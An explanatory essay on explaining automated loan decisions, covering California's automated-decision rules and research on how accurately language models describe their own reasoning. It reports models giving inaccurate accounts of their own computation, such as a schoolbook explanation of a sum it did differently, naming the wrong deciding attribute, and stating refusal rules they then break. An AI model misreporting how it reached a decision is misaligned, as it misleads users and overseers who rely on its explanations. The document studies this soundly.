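California requires different explanations at different times. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the parts described here. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing, jobs, education and health care.

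Before using such a system on people's data, a business must give them a notice describing the system's purpose, how it processes personal information to reach a decision, which categories of information affect the output, and how the business uses that output. The notice must also cover people's right to request access and, where it applies, their right to opt out. People therefore get a general explanation while they can still act on it, which Vredenburgh's argument about planning supports.

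After the decision, a person can ask how the system processed her information to produce an output about her, and what the outcome was. The business may answer with the output and the parameters that produced it. As in the EU ruling, the standard is whether she can understand how the system used her data, so two businesses could meet it with different answers. Unlike in the EU, a business can leave out trade secrets without first submitting them to a regulator or a court.

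The rules would help job applicants and tenants more than someone in Ana's position. California's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers, including most of what a bank collects for a loan. Someone refused a loan by a California bank would usually have to rely on Regulation B and its short list of reasons.

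## When a language model describes its own way of deciding

Suppose the lender drops Rule A and has a language model read each application and answer "approve" or "refuse". Ana can now ask the system how it decides, which she couldn't do with a scorecard. She will almost certainly get a fluent answer, but it may not describe the model accurately.

The most familiar general explanation of language models, that they predict the next word, is accurate. A model picks a word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. But it would have done the same if it had approved Ana's loan. The explanation is equally true of every answer the model produces, so it can't explain why this one was "refuse".

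Saying that a model predicts the next word also leaves out most of how it arrives at that word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers examined activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found the concept "rabbit" active before the second line began, although they had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the concept, the model ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted the concept "green", it ended the line with "green". The model wrote each version of the line one word at a time, so someone who knew only that it predicts the next word could not have told which ending to expect, or why.

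A model can also describe itself correctly without examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to. Ana needs a description of the rule that the model learned, which is harder to supply.

### How a model explained a sum

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and the model could have described any other sum the same way.

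The researchers also traced the computation and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, reports the same paths in the conversation where the model gave its schoolbook account.

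According to the researchers, the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but it learns to do arithmetic directly, as training adjusts the network towards right answers. Nothing in that process makes its explanations match the method it uses.

Checking the model's answer wouldn't expose the false account, because the schoolbook method also gives 95. The false account would matter more if the model got a sum wrong, because a person who trusted it would look for a forgotten carry when the real fault might be a poor estimate of the total. The account would also fit poorly with the EU ruling on credit scores, which requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

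This is one example from a small and now old model, and Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. The example shows that a model can give a false account of how it reached an answer, but not how often this happens.

### Reporting weights that nobody wrote down

To measure how accurate such accounts are, researchers need a model whose decision rule they already know. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such models by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means training them further on new examples.

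They started with 100 characters who each had one kind of choice to make. Macbeth was buying a condo, for instance, and Thor a refrigerator. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and +100. A character always preferred the option with the higher score:

score = the sum, over the five attributes, of weight × value

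The values are rescaled so that different units are comparable. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area, +40 for ceiling height and 0 for everything else. A condo with values of 0.9 for floor area and 0.5 for ceiling height scores −72 + 20 = −52, and one with 0.3 and 0.2 scores −24 + 8 = −16. Macbeth chooses the second, which is smaller and has lower ceilings.

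The experiment then had three steps:

1. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The examples never mentioned the weights.
2. They gave the models 50 new choices for each character and calculated which weights best accounted for the results. These matched the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.
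3. In separate conversations, they showed the models further pairs of options and asked only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They averaged ten such reports for each character.

The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Squaring these correlations shows that the reports account for 29% and 25% of the variation in the real weights. The reports contained real information, but they would often be badly wrong about a particular attribute.

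Because the weights were random, the models could not succeed just by reporting common preferences. A model that chose condos as most people do could correctly report a liking for high ceilings simply because its training data are full of people who like them. With random weights, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings. As a check, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, without the fine-tuning, and those models' reports had almost no relationship to the weights (0.10 and −0.01). Using separate conversations also kept the models from seeing their earlier choices and working out the weights from them, as an outsider would.

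Further training raised the correlations substantially, to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers showed the models correct reports for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The new correlations were not far below 0.80, which is roughly the highest found in people, according to Plunkett and colleagues.

The improvement also extended to choices the fine-tuning had not covered. For 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the models had to rely on the preferences they already attributed to each character. Training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But these were choices between two options with five attributes, and nobody tested whether the training would help a model describe how it reads a loan application written in free text.

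The source of the reports is also unclear. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that fine-tuning may have stored a fact about each character's preferences alongside the preferences themselves, in which case the model recalls that fact instead of monitoring its own decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible. The difference may not matter to Ana if the report is accurate, but it should matter to her lender, because retraining could change the model's decisions and leave the stored fact the same.

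*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), a follow-up with open models, offers some evidence on this point. The researchers trained five sizes of the Qwen3 model on choices by 100 characters, with no training on reports. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new preferences, and its reports lagged far behind its choices. Early in the training of one version, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, while its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Testing only the choices would have shown a modest improvement and missed the much larger one in self-description.

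Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that chose equally well but reported badly. In the accurate group, choosing and reporting both depended most on the same layer of the network. In the other group, choosing depended most on a layer 11 steps later. This suggests that accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe. But the two groups overlapped, so the method can't yet be used to confirm that an individual model reports accurately, including the lender's model that gave Ana its explanation.

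### Naming the attribute that mattered most

A model in ordinary use has no implanted weights to check its reports against. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, therefore inferred the weights from behaviour. They asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and to name the attribute that had mattered most. They tested four model families, each with and without extended reasoning.

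For each model and topic, they fitted a simple rule to the choices in 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. Counting low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1, the rule is:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + the sum, over the four attributes, of weight × (A's level − B's level)

Each term in the sum is one attribute's contribution. The attribute that contributes most to the predicted option counts as the one that drove the choice.

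Suppose the fitted weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1.2 for safety, and the constant is zero. Drug A has high efficacy and low safety, drug B has medium efficacy and high safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal. Efficacy contributes 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 in favour of A, and safety contributes 1.2 × (−2) = −2.4, in favour of B. The rule predicts B because of safety, even though efficacy has the larger weight. A model that gave "efficacy" as its reason would be using its general ranking to explain a case that the ranking doesn't fit, much as the overall ranking of inputs in Rule A put Ana's missed payment last.

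The fitted rules predicted 80.4% of the choices in the new problems. The models' own statements matched the rules less often:

| Topic | Attributes | Named attribute matched the one that drove the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Efficacy, adherence, safety, durability | 57.4% |
| Policy | Effectiveness, compliance, safety, ease of implementation | 69.7% |
| Software | Capability, ease of adoption, reliability, maintainability | 55.9% |

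Naming one of the four at random would have matched 25% of the time. Results ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano on software without extended reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini on policy with extended reasoning.

These percentages make the models look somewhat worse than they are. If safety contributes 2.4 to a choice and efficacy 2.3, a model that names efficacy has described the decision fairly well, but the comparison counts its answer as wrong. The named attribute differed from the fitted one 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, and 11% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

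Some of the remaining disagreement could come from errors in the fitted rule, a surrogate model that mispredicts about one choice in five. Freedman and Toni tested this by taking 314 cases of disagreement and removing one attribute at a time from the question. The rule was usually the better guide to which attribute had mattered. Removing the attribute identified by the rule changed the language model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the language model had named.

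The models' answers were still sensible rather than random, which makes the wrong ones hard for a reader to spot. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the thickness of the border on its label, the models almost never named the border as the most important attribute.

### Intended and actual behaviour

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also describe their models, in long published documents about how they want the models to behave. These explanations are general because they cover all cases, but they describe only the intended behaviour.

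A scorecard's published text can be the rule itself, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from a trained network. In Constitutional AI, one method of training, developers write a list of principles and use it to generate feedback on a model's answers, and that feedback changes the network. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) likewise describes such a constitution as a document that designers use in training and says that it doesn't specify what the model has learned.

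The same applies to a lender that instructs its model to ignore postcodes. The instruction is good evidence of what the lender wants, but to find out whether postcodes still affect the decisions, someone has to change the postcode in otherwise identical applications and compare the results. The instruction is still worth publishing because it gives people like Ana a standard to hold the lender to. If the model departs from it, she can call that a fault and not just a result she dislikes.

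The rules a model states don't fully match how it acts. Mittal asked four models to state their policies on 45 categories of harmful request, such as whether they always refuse or make exceptions, and then tested whether they acted accordingly. A score of 1 would mean that a model's actions always matched its stated rules.

| Model | Categories where it claimed to refuse every request | Consistency with its stated rules |
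|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 0.245 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 0.294 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 0.545 |
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 0.800 |

The most consistent model, o4-mini, gave no testable rule for 13 categories, and those don't count towards its score. The most common failure was claiming to refuse everything and then complying.

These scores are probably too harsh. Most of the test requests were reworded versions of plainly harmful ones, and the test counted a long reply as compliance if it contained none of 48 refusal phrases, even if the reply was just confused. DeepSeek-V3.1 also sorted the stated rules into types, although Mittal wanted a judge from outside the group. All four models are now old. Still, these flaws are unlikely to explain a score as low as 0.245.

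Models' broader self-descriptions are no more accurate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own traits with people's ratings of their behaviour, and found an average correlation of 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, within single models, higher self-ratings on several traits generally went with less of the behaviour.

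*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that models base these self-descriptions largely on how AI agents behave in general. Models' answers about themselves helped predict their behaviour, but answers about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did, scoring 0.35 against 0.24. The largest models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying what was peculiar to themselves. A lender's model might therefore give Ana a reasonable description of how language models tend to judge loans, but little information about how that particular model judges them.

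### Predicting a model from what it says

An imperfect self-description can still be useful if it helps people or other systems predict the model's behavior. *Position* (2026) divides models' self-descriptions into two types that roughly match explanations of a system's general logic and explanations of a single case. The most thorough test of 2026 measured how far explanations of single cases extend to similar ones.

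Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Five other models then predicted what the first would say about a similar case that differed in one or two details. They did this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

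gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with actual gains from 11% to 37%. They helped most with predictions about diabetes (43% on average) and least with those about moral dilemmas (6%).

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the four men died both times. GPT-5.2 had explained its first decision with a general rule that it didn't follow in the second.

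The small amount of evidence available suggests that people gain less from these explanations than other models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the next question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. If Ana read a fluent account of how the lender's model decides, she could become much more confident about her next result but hardly better at predicting it.

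Researchers disagree about whether a model can explain itself better than an outsider can. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also reports an advantage, after training on the task. But Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found none. They trained models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and other models trained on the same data predicted it equally well. These results may be compatible, because only Karvonen's outside models had learned from many experiments on the model in question.

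The training made models better at these predictions, including on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Training them to write explanations in free text worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues got their correct answers by experiment. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code whose inputs were named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the inputs were renamed "a" and "b". An AI agent runs 5 to 15 such experiments to investigate one behaviour, which costs about 1 to 2 dollars in total. At that price, a lender could run Ana's application 30 times with the missed payment and 30 times without it, and tell her how often the model refused her in each version.
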